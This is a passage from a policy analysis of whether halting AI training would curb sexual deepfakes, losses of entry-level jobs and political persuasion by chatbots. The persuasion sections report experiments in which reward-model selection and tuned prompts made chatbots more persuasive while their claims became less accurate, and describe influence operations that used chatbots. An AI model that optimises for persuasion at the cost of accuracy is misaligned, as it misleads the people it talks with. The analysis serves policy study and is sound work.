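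None of the fake sections showed a significant fall, though they should have fallen below their controls if the law and the shutdown had reduced activity overall. 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more posts a week than its control, and the deepfake section of a second site had about 740 more. The third site's section for AI-generated images also grew.

The researchers could not separate the effect of the bill from that of the shutdown. The rise on the second site also began before the House vote, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. The data end in September 2025, about four months after the Act became law, and the researchers saw no sign that the sites were taking anything down. So the study measures reactions to the law's arrival, and stricter enforcement might work better. It is still fairly good evidence that people moved elsewhere when one site closed. MrDeepfakes had opened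 a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

Limits set by hosting sites had a similar result. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment processors. Users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite removal requests. Cui and colleagues later found that almost all the sexual models circulating on the 4chan board came from a single archive. Civitai or Hugging Face had deleted 63% of that archive's models at least once.

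Such bans may still put off people who are only mildly interested, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that this kind of friction reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it. That is plausible because most people on the 4chan board cannot make the images themselves and ask others to do it, but nobody has measured how many people the bans have put off.

X's own limits applied to millions of users at once and came within about two weeks of the first images, far sooner than any regulator's decision. The company could impose them only because it controlled the model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample ends on the day of the first limit, so it doesn't measure how much the volume of images fell afterward. App stores have similar power over a single product. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store.

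### Newer models or easier access?

The sharpest drop in sexual use of any image model came after Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual content by model version, they got 128 results for the 2.x versions, more than 179,000 for the 1.x versions and at least 300,000 for SDXL, released in July 2023, for which the company seems to have dropped the filtering. Users complained that 2.0 was useless for nudity and celebrities, but most of them could go back to version 1, so the filter probably did little to reduce the total number of deepfakes. Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a model won't be used this way. Alibaba reported filtering Wan's training data, yet people now use Wan to make most of the fake videos on the 4chan board.

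A new generation of image models can therefore make this harm worse or better, depending on what its developer does. The next-generation reply still has some support. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Of the Flux versions that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% for Stable Diffusion. Deepfake versions of Flux had almost as many downloads on Civitai after five months as those of Stable Diffusion had after two years. Some of this may be due to the site's growth and the spread of LoRA, but better image quality probably played a part.

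Newer models also put more people at risk of becoming victims. Celebrities were once the easiest targets because a user needed many photographs. Current tools need only one, and a video model can animate it into a short clip. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, reported that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large means it had found very few in 2024, but the number clearly rose.

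However, halt proposals do not target these models. Wan runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The pause requested in the 2023 letter, on systems more powerful than GPT-4, would probably not have stopped anyone from training Flux or Wan. A halt that prevented such models would have to cover much smaller developers in several countries, whose training runs are easier to hide.

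The surge in volume came from a product, Grok. The centre's estimate for it works out at about 273,000 images a day, while Cui and colleagues found about 590 a day on the 4chan board. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 4chan count includes only explicit material and covers a single forum, but a gap of more than 400 times is too large for definitions alone to explain. Anyone on X could request an image by typing a sentence under a stranger's photograph, whereas people on 4chan had to find someone with the skill to make one, and a small group made much of the material.

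The ability to make such images was not new. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted 34 providers of them, which together had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. The editing feature on X may have run on a better model than those services had, in which case the argument about next-generation models would apply slightly to the Grok episode too. But X could have left the feature out, or blocked requests to undress people from the start, without a halt to training.

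Video is the part of this harm that a halt could still limit. The clips on the 4chan board mostly last five to eight seconds, and video takes much more computing power to make than still images do. Models that could make longer video with less computing power would worsen the abuse in ways that present models can't. To prevent that, a halt would have to begin before a developer published the weights of such a model, and include the companies that publish weights.

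## Entry-level jobs and the spread of AI through firms

AI eliminates a job, or keeps it from being advertised, only when a firm decides that software can do enough of the work. Firms usually decide this slowly, whereas anyone with a downloaded model can make a sexual deepfake alone. Most of the evidence so far concerns entry-level jobs. Firms often cut hiring before they lay anyone off, and junior staff do much of the drafting, summarising and simple coding that AI already does fairly well.

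### A 19% gap among young American workers

The best-known figures come from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure" to AI, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

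Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, employment of people the same age grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the others, since 89 is 19% less than 110. Total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the loss.

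By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers were not leaving or losing those jobs more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see how people in each occupation use AI. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, and held up or grew where they mostly use it as an aid.

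Differences in education weaken the case that AI caused this. Exposed occupations tend to need a degree, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the fall in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates may have fared badly in recent years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI is good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove some of AI's real effect. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

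Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed occupations improved by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since worsened by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 to explain.

ADP's sample may not represent the country well because it overrepresents larger firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. So 19% describes ADP's sample well but is probably too high for the whole United States.

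### Remote work as another explanation

Most jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked 683 occupations by exposure to AI and to remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Remote work could make firms less keen to hire juniors, who need supervision and learn a lot from the people sitting near them. A study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore attribute effects of remote work to AI.

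Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires, taken mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The junior share of new hires fell in all four countries from late 2022. Taken separately, AI and remote work each seem to explain the fall. In one comparison, the junior share fell 1.34 points more in an occupation one standard deviation above the average in AI exposure than in an average occupation. The equivalent figure for remote work was 1.69. When the researchers put both into the same equation, remote work still accounted for 1.42 points and AI for only 0.41.

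They also found that firms which advertised remote or hybrid posts in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. They had no similar record of which firms had adopted AI, so they tested remote work more directly than AI. Their data end in 2025 and cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring, and they say they do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this test as closely as they could on ADP's payroll data. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. They think the results may differ because profiles and payrolls cover different people, and because the studies define juniors differently, by job and work history in the profile data and by age in the payroll data.

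The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Employ America, a think tank, notes that recent graduates already had higher unemployment than other workers in early 2021, and that the gap has grown since.

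Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that people have worried about most. They used the Current Population Survey, the American government's monthly household survey, to measure unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had finished studying. The rate for this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because a new class is looking for work. Fairlie and Wu thought that 2026 might be the first summer when firms used AI widely enough for any effect to show. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

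This is consistent with the 19% gap. A graduate who cannot find work as a junior analyst and takes a hospital job instead still counts as employed, and the ADP data show that kind of shift toward less exposed work. The household survey's samples are also small when divided by age and education, so it could miss a modest effect.

The November 2026 revision of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) used the same household survey, but counted workers in each occupation as well as the unemployed. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard deviation rise in its exposure to AI. Unemployment among them did not rise. Most of the decline came from office and customer service jobs and from young people without a degree, which suggests that public worry about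 graduates is partly misplaced. After the strictest adjustment for remote work, at least half of the decline remained, though the estimate was less precise.

Ahn and Carollo (2026) also found that the rate at which workers find or switch jobs has fallen more for those in highly exposed jobs than for others. So fewer young people are probably entering exposed occupations, and remote work probably explains part of the change. AI's share is still uncertain, and none of these studies can measure it directly.

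### How far use trails ability

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and asks whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% did, according to Employ America. The Bureau later began to ask about AI in any part of the business, so the newer figures are not comparable with that one. On the broader question, the share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, which is slow growth for a period in which developers released several new generations of models. These figures count firms equally regardless of size, so the share of employees whose firm uses AI is probably higher.

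A firm can also use AI more without much change in what it produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software development, which adopted AI earlier than most fields. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A likely reason is that people still have to review the code, decide what to ship and persuade someone to use it. If so, a model that writes code faster would help less than the gain in coding suggests.

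Critics of training halts often add that most firms do not use the newest models anyway. Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of the AI company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with" and would keep adopting AI even if no newer models came out. This is her opinion, and she gives no figures for how many firms use each model. The same article cites an index from Ramp, a business-spending company, which found that the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI developers' revenue from firms.

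Heavy spending by a few firms makes her claim plausible, but not certain. A firm that pays for a chatbot subscription may get newer models automatically when the developer updates it. The top 1% may also include many of the largest employers, in which case the newest models could affect many jobs even if most firms don't use them.

The spread of AI can also slow down. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reported in September that the monthly number of firms newly adopting AI was 17% lower than in July. Over the same period, the gap in job advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% to 29%. Revelio Labs sells workforce data, and two months is too short to show a trend, but these figures do not fit a steady acceleration.

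### Newer models and paid work

If each new generation of models can do much more paid work than the last, halting training might protect jobs that present models cannot yet do. OpenAI's GDPval, a test released in September 2025, measures how well models do tasks from paid work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks based on real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judged its work at least as good as the expert's.

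The scores rose quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 12%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored about 39%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with just under 48%. OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI designed the test and reported its own models' results, but that is unlikely to account for an increase this large.

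A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and all the files the model needs, which is seldom true of a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, is harder. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI system's version in place of the freelancer's. The best system at the launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Newer models did better than older ones when the judges compared their work directly, but almost none of it was good enough to sell. These results are about a year old, so they are poor evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

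Neither GDPval nor the other test measures the ability that matters for jobs, which is the ability of the AI products firms have installed. GDPval alone would favour the next-generation reply, because ability has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI, and in that case halting training does better than freezing use.

Dominski and colleagues came closer to testing the reply on actual jobs. They divided AI's progress into four stages: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and agents. For each stage, language models from three companies rated nearly 100,000 small pieces of work, estimating how much time AI would save, whether it could finish the work alone, and whether a person would keep an advantage. The researchers dated the start of wide use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models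 and January 2026 for agents.

Employment of workers under 30 in the occupations whose exposure rose most fell by 3% to 5% over three-year periods ending in 2025, and by about 8% over those ending in 2026. This would be expected if each stage did more damage than the last, but later periods also gave firms more time to act on what chatbots could already do. The technical occupations, where AI's abilities advanced the most, contributed little to the decline. Customer service, where firms had been trying chatbots from the beginning, contributed a lot. That fits slow diffusion better than it fits the next-generation reply, though both are probably partly right.

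An experiment in Germany gives the reply some indirect support. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, ran it as part of a postal and online survey of 1,435 firms, most of whose respondents were probably senior managers. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra staff. A random half were told the work was standardised, and the rest that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. If a future model handled judgement and context reliably, some of that reluctance would presumably go, and more junior jobs would be at risk.

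Managers' survey answers are weaker evidence than what they do, and large firms are overrepresented in the survey. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff, who could supervise it. The managers instead expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, though by less than hiring of juniors.

### When it is optimal to adopt slowly

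The most relevant economic model of how fast a society should adopt a potentially dangerous technology is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) by Todd Lensman and Daron Acemoglu, who signed the 2023 pause letter. It assumes that every sector of the economy can use either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether misuse of the new technology could cause a disaster. A disaster does more damage the more productive the technology has become, and afterwards some sectors that use it cannot switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

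Waiting is valuable because it gives people time to learn about a technology's risk. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then speed up as it becomes more productive and people learn more. They also find that if the damage is large enough, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because in a sector that cannot switch back, the damage grows with the technology.

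A simplified version with invented figures shows the trade-off. O is the productivity of the old technology, N is the productivity of the new one, p is the probability that the new technology is dangerous, r is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and D is the damage, measured in years of a sector's output with the new technology. Using the new technology for a year adds N − O to output and causes damage of p × r × D × N on average. It is worth using when the gain is larger than the damage, or when N/O is greater than 1/(1 − p × r × D).

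Suppose p is 50%, r is 10%, and D is 2 in a low-risk sector and 8 in a high-risk sector. If ten years pass without a disaster, p falls to about 26%. The table shows how productive the new technology must be, as a multiple of the old technology's productivity, before a sector should use it.

| | Low-risk sector | High-risk sector |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| After ten years without a disaster | 1.05 | 1.26 |

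A firm that does not bear the damage will adopt the new technology as soon as N is greater than O, which is too early in both sectors. A 10% tax on everything produced with the new technology would make firms wait until N/O reached 1.11, which is right for the low-risk sector but much too soon for the high-risk one. A 40% tax would be right for the high-risk sector, but it would keep low-risk firms from using a technology that is already worth adopting. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore conclude that a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. The more the sectors differ in potential damage, the stronger the case for separate limits, though a uniform limit would work just as well if all sectors were equally risky.

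Acemoglu and Lensman model limits on adoption, not a training halt. In the simplified version, a halt would freeze N. If N were then 1.3 times O, firms in the high-risk sector would still find the new technology profitable, although society would do better to wait. A limit on adoption in that sector would stop them from using it. A halt would have the benefit of keeping the possible damage, which depends on N, from growing, but it would also deprive low-risk sectors of future improvements.

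The model fits misuse better than it fits job losses. Jobs disappear gradually and governments can observe the losses as they happen, so they learn less by waiting to see whether a disaster occurs. Anyone who wants to slow automation to protect workers needs a different argument.

### Giving workers time

People who lose work to a machine need time to find another occupation, and many cannot borrow enough to live on while they look. *Inefficient Automation* (2022), by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, models firms that ignore these two difficulties and therefore automate too fast. In the model, a government that cannot fully make up for workers' lack of credit should slow automation, even if it does not care about inequality. Slowing automation still brings worthwhile gains when the government also provides generous social insurance.

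In *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo recommend temporary taxes on technologies that replace workers. The taxes spread the losses over more years and give people time to move to other work. They are temporary because delay no longer helps once workers have moved. Lehr and Restrepo applied their formulas to the automation of routine jobs and to import competition from China.

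These models only partly fit the present situation. They mainly concern workers who lose their jobs, while the evidence for AI mostly shows young people failing to get a first one. Young people have few savings, so the difficulty with borrowing is probably worse for them, but they can change course more easily than someone who has spent ten years in an occupation. Firms may later run short of experienced staff if nobody learns the work as a junior. Lambert and Schindler also cite earlier research on lasting harm to people who start their careers in a bad year.

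Governments could use the extra time too. In a column in Mint, the economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of the Reserve Bank of India, argues that society is not ready for AI on a large scale. He wants firms to redesign work around their existing staff instead of replacing them, and mentions taxes on companies' use of AI and credits for training employees, which few governments have introduced. He also sees an advantage in building data centres more slowly. There would be less computing power for training AI, and AI would be more expensive to use, so replacing workers would be less attractive.

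A training halt, by contrast, would probably make AI cheaper to use, because developers could serve customers with their training chips, unless the halt removed those chips or limited what they could do. Developers would also have a strong incentive to put more effort into sales. Rajan mentions Ode, a joint venture that Anthropic set up to bring AI into companies outside the technology industry with the help of its own engineers. A training halt would not stop that venture.

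How long a halt would delay job losses depends largely on why firms are slow to adopt AI. If firms take years to start using a new ability, a halt would change little until those years had passed, and a firm that was behind could use the halt to adopt older abilities. But if a firm is waiting for a model good enough to do a job without any reorganisation, a one-year halt would delay the loss of that job by about a year.

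The evidence points more toward a long lag. Fairlie and Wu thought that summer 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, might be the first time effects on graduates could show up. The young workers' gap in ADP's data opened while most firms were not using AI, and older models were already useful in the occupations that shrank most. Slower adoption would therefore probably give the jobs that are shrinking now more time than a training halt would. A halt is more like insurance against a future model that could replace staff quickly and without much preparation. That insurance could be very valuable if such a model is close, because firms and governments would have little warning.

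Slowing adoption also has drawbacks. A tax on all AI use would charge firms as much for using AI to help staff as for using it to replace them, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found declines in employment among young workers only where AI was used to replace staff. The tax on both sectors has the same weakness. A narrower tax would have to distinguish the two uses, and firms would have a strong incentive to describe replacement as help.

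### California's rule on dismissals

In 2026 California adopted a much narrower restriction on use, banning employers from dismissing workers solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar rule, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. The ban applies whichever model an employer uses, even an old, simple scoring program, so a training halt could not replace it. Employers can still use AI for everything else, including advice on whom to dismiss.

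The rule addresses a real unfairness, since a dismissed worker has little chance of correcting a mistake if nobody at the firm made the decision. But it will do little about entry-level jobs. In ADP's data, young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, and the gap came from firms hiring fewer of them. It would presumably also be legal for a manager to approve the system's choices without examining them, or to decide personally to close a department and give its work to software. A similar rule for hiring would be hard to enforce, because an employer does not have to explain why it never advertised a job.

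## Political persuasion by chatbots

The first danger named in the 2023 letter was propaganda flooding public debate. Chatbots can go further than ordinary propaganda by arguing with people one at a time and answering their objections. Campaigning for a policy or a charity is legitimate, but a persuasive chatbot does harm when its operator deceives people, hides who is behind it or gains influence that rivals cannot match. Experiments on persuasion are useful here because, unlike the job statistics, they separate the effect of a larger model from the effects of post-training and of the prompt, the operator's written instructions to the model.

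### Larger models and better-trained ones

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) measured how 720 messages on ten American political issues, written by 24 language models of very different sizes, affected 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large or smaller, and most of their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic.

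A single message cannot answer a reader's objections, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with statements of the position from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between people the model tried to persuade and a control group who had no such conversation.

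A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The models differed more than ten-thousandfold in pretraining computation. Across all of them, each tenfold increase added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect. To isolate the role of size, the researchers also gave a group of open-weight models identical post-training, and among these, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among closed models, which companies had post-trained in their own ways, they found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

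The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe that both used about the same amount of pretraining and differed only in their post-training. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger models.

The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model", a version of GPT-4o that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for two open-weight Llama models from Meta. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Closed models gained about 0.6 points on average. Training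 the Llama models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

Prompts mattered about as much as the reward model. The best prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, and it was 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for other strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values, were less effective. Information about the person, which many people fear will let AI target voters individually, added only 0.43 points.

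A tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points, so a gain of g points is equivalent to multiplying the computation by 10^(g/1.59). The table gives this multiplier for the main results.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in pretraining computation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | about 2 times |
| Ten times the pretraining computation | 1.59 | 10 times |
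| Prompt to use facts instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 | about 28 times |
| Reward model added to the Llama models | 2.32 | about 29 times |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | about 160 times |

The equivalents are rough because the 95% interval for the gain from a tenfold increase is 1.07 to 2.13 points. The last figure could therefore be anywhere from about 44 to 1,900. Even a 44-fold increase is more than a developer could easily make from one generation to the next.

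### The cost in accuracy

The number of checkable claims a chatbot made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and judged 81% of them accurate. Accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models too, but only by about 2 points.

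Inaccuracy itself probably did not make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model seems to get more claims wrong when it has to produce many of them quickly. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

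### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in typed conversations with British participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. One group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters on the same 100-point scale, and 5.9 points more persuasive than 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

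The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI system wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers had the AI system write replies of about 55 words with a delay of 92 seconds, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

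This supports the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly by the volume of claims they make. It also makes the loss of accuracy more worrying, because inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI system increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. In another experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. However, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most,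 so the attitude figures are a poor guide to what people will do.

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI system's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI system nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

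The 2026 experiments used commercial models from different companies and did not vary size separately, so their results don't change the comparison between size and post-training. They do show that AI is now more persuasive than the best human persuaders in this setting, and that much of its advantage comes from writing quickly, which older chatbots could also do.

### Newer generations

Two studies led from Yale give better support to the reply that the next generation of models could be more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than videos by human advocates, including ordinary campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer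 models on 19,145 people. On a question about university fees for illegal immigrants, four of them raised support by about 20 percentage points on average, against 13.5 for a campaign video. The gap was larger on the minimum wage, although the figure for the video came from the earlier study. Chen and colleagues concluded that general gains in ability had made models substantially more persuasive.

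The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The chatbots in the 2025 experiments wrote a median of 258 to 281 words per conversation, and their instructions, modelled on canvassers' training, emphasised listening and sympathy. The newer ones wrote 614 to 757 words and had different instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from prompts and length, and the rest from pretraining or post-training.

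Persuasiveness does not closely follow a model's general ability either. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four companies' models in both experiments, although xAI had reported an excellent score for it on a hard test of expert knowledge. Prompts had a large but unpredictable effect. GPT-5 raised support for its side by 20 points when its prompt only asked it to persuade, but by 11 when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst models in the same experiment, though all of these estimates are imprecise. The 2025 finding about fact-based prompts therefore does not hold for every newer model.

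### What a halt would have to cover

If developers had stopped pretraining at the end of 2024, they would not have built larger models, which by the Science estimates would have prevented a gain in persuasion of perhaps 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation. OpenAI could still have released the more persuasive GPT-4o of March 2025, and anyone could still have built a reward model or written a better prompt. A halt on pretraining alone would therefore not prevent these changes, which produce larger gains in persuasion.

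A halt to all training would also cover post-training, and it might work in a big company. It would have prevented the March 2025 change to GPT-4o and the drop in accuracy that came with it. But post-training can also make a model more truthful. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points, although the models became no more persuasive. A halt without exceptions would also stop such improvements.

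As with sexual deepfakes, a halt aimed at frontier models would not stop outsiders from adapting small ones. Training the small Llama model took about a twenty-eighth of the computation that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models could match the persuasiveness of huge proprietary ones. The claim holds for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but not for the March 2025 version, which scored almost 12 points in a later experiment.

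The small Llama model also relied on a larger one, a reward model that the researchers trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The reward model chose the replies, and the Llama model's weights stayed the same. A rule against modifying models would not have covered this, but OpenAI could have refused to do the fine-tuning. An operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need to train an open-weight model to choose the replies, and the experiments do not show how well that would work.

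Such an operator would also need thousands of conversations, with a measure of how much each person's opinion changed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on these experiments, does not share most of the transcripts from the 2026 study, partly because people could use them to train persuasion models. Withholding the transcripts restricts data rather than models, and may slow small operators more than a halt to pretraining would.

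### Influence operations outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics for several minutes, but a real operator has to find people who will do it for nothing. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, including the cost of getting people's attention, persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, against about $100 by traditional campaigning. But traditional campaigning could reach large numbers of people much more easily, so the researchers doubted that chatbots yet posed a substantial threat to democracies.

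The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of starting a conversation divided by the chance that it changes the voter's mind. If newer models are 50% more persuasive and nothing else changes, the estimate falls to about $32 to $49. Cutting the cost of starting a conversation by a third would lower the estimate just as much, and a training halt would not prevent that.

Reports on actual influence operations mostly describe posts on social media. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), its series of case studies on accounts it has banned, OpenAI notes that operators usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. In one case, a China-linked operation spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread. Most of its posts had little or no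 visible engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that popular accounts had passed the claims on.

Other operations did better, but apparently not because of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to explain most of the difference. In another case, ChatGPT accounts in Russia promoted a supposed institute of world-class experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, so the operators had not needed AI to fill the site.

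AI saves influence operators work. People running one campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it polish their internal reports. More capable models will probably save operators more work, so a halt to training could limit how much a small team can expand its output, though greater output alone would not give the team an audience.

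This evidence has gaps. OpenAI can describe only the operations it has detected, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that its product was not decisive. View counts do not measure changes of mind. Most importantly, the published figures on reach cover posts, although chatbots persuade best in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to exchange messages with individual voters. The figures show that AI-written posts have rarely found large audiences, but they are only weak evidence about conversations.

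General-purpose chatbots already have people's attention, since hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give influence to the companies that build the models, which can decide which positions the models will argue for. A company could change those positions during a training halt by writing a new prompt.

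### Rules on campaigning and disclosure

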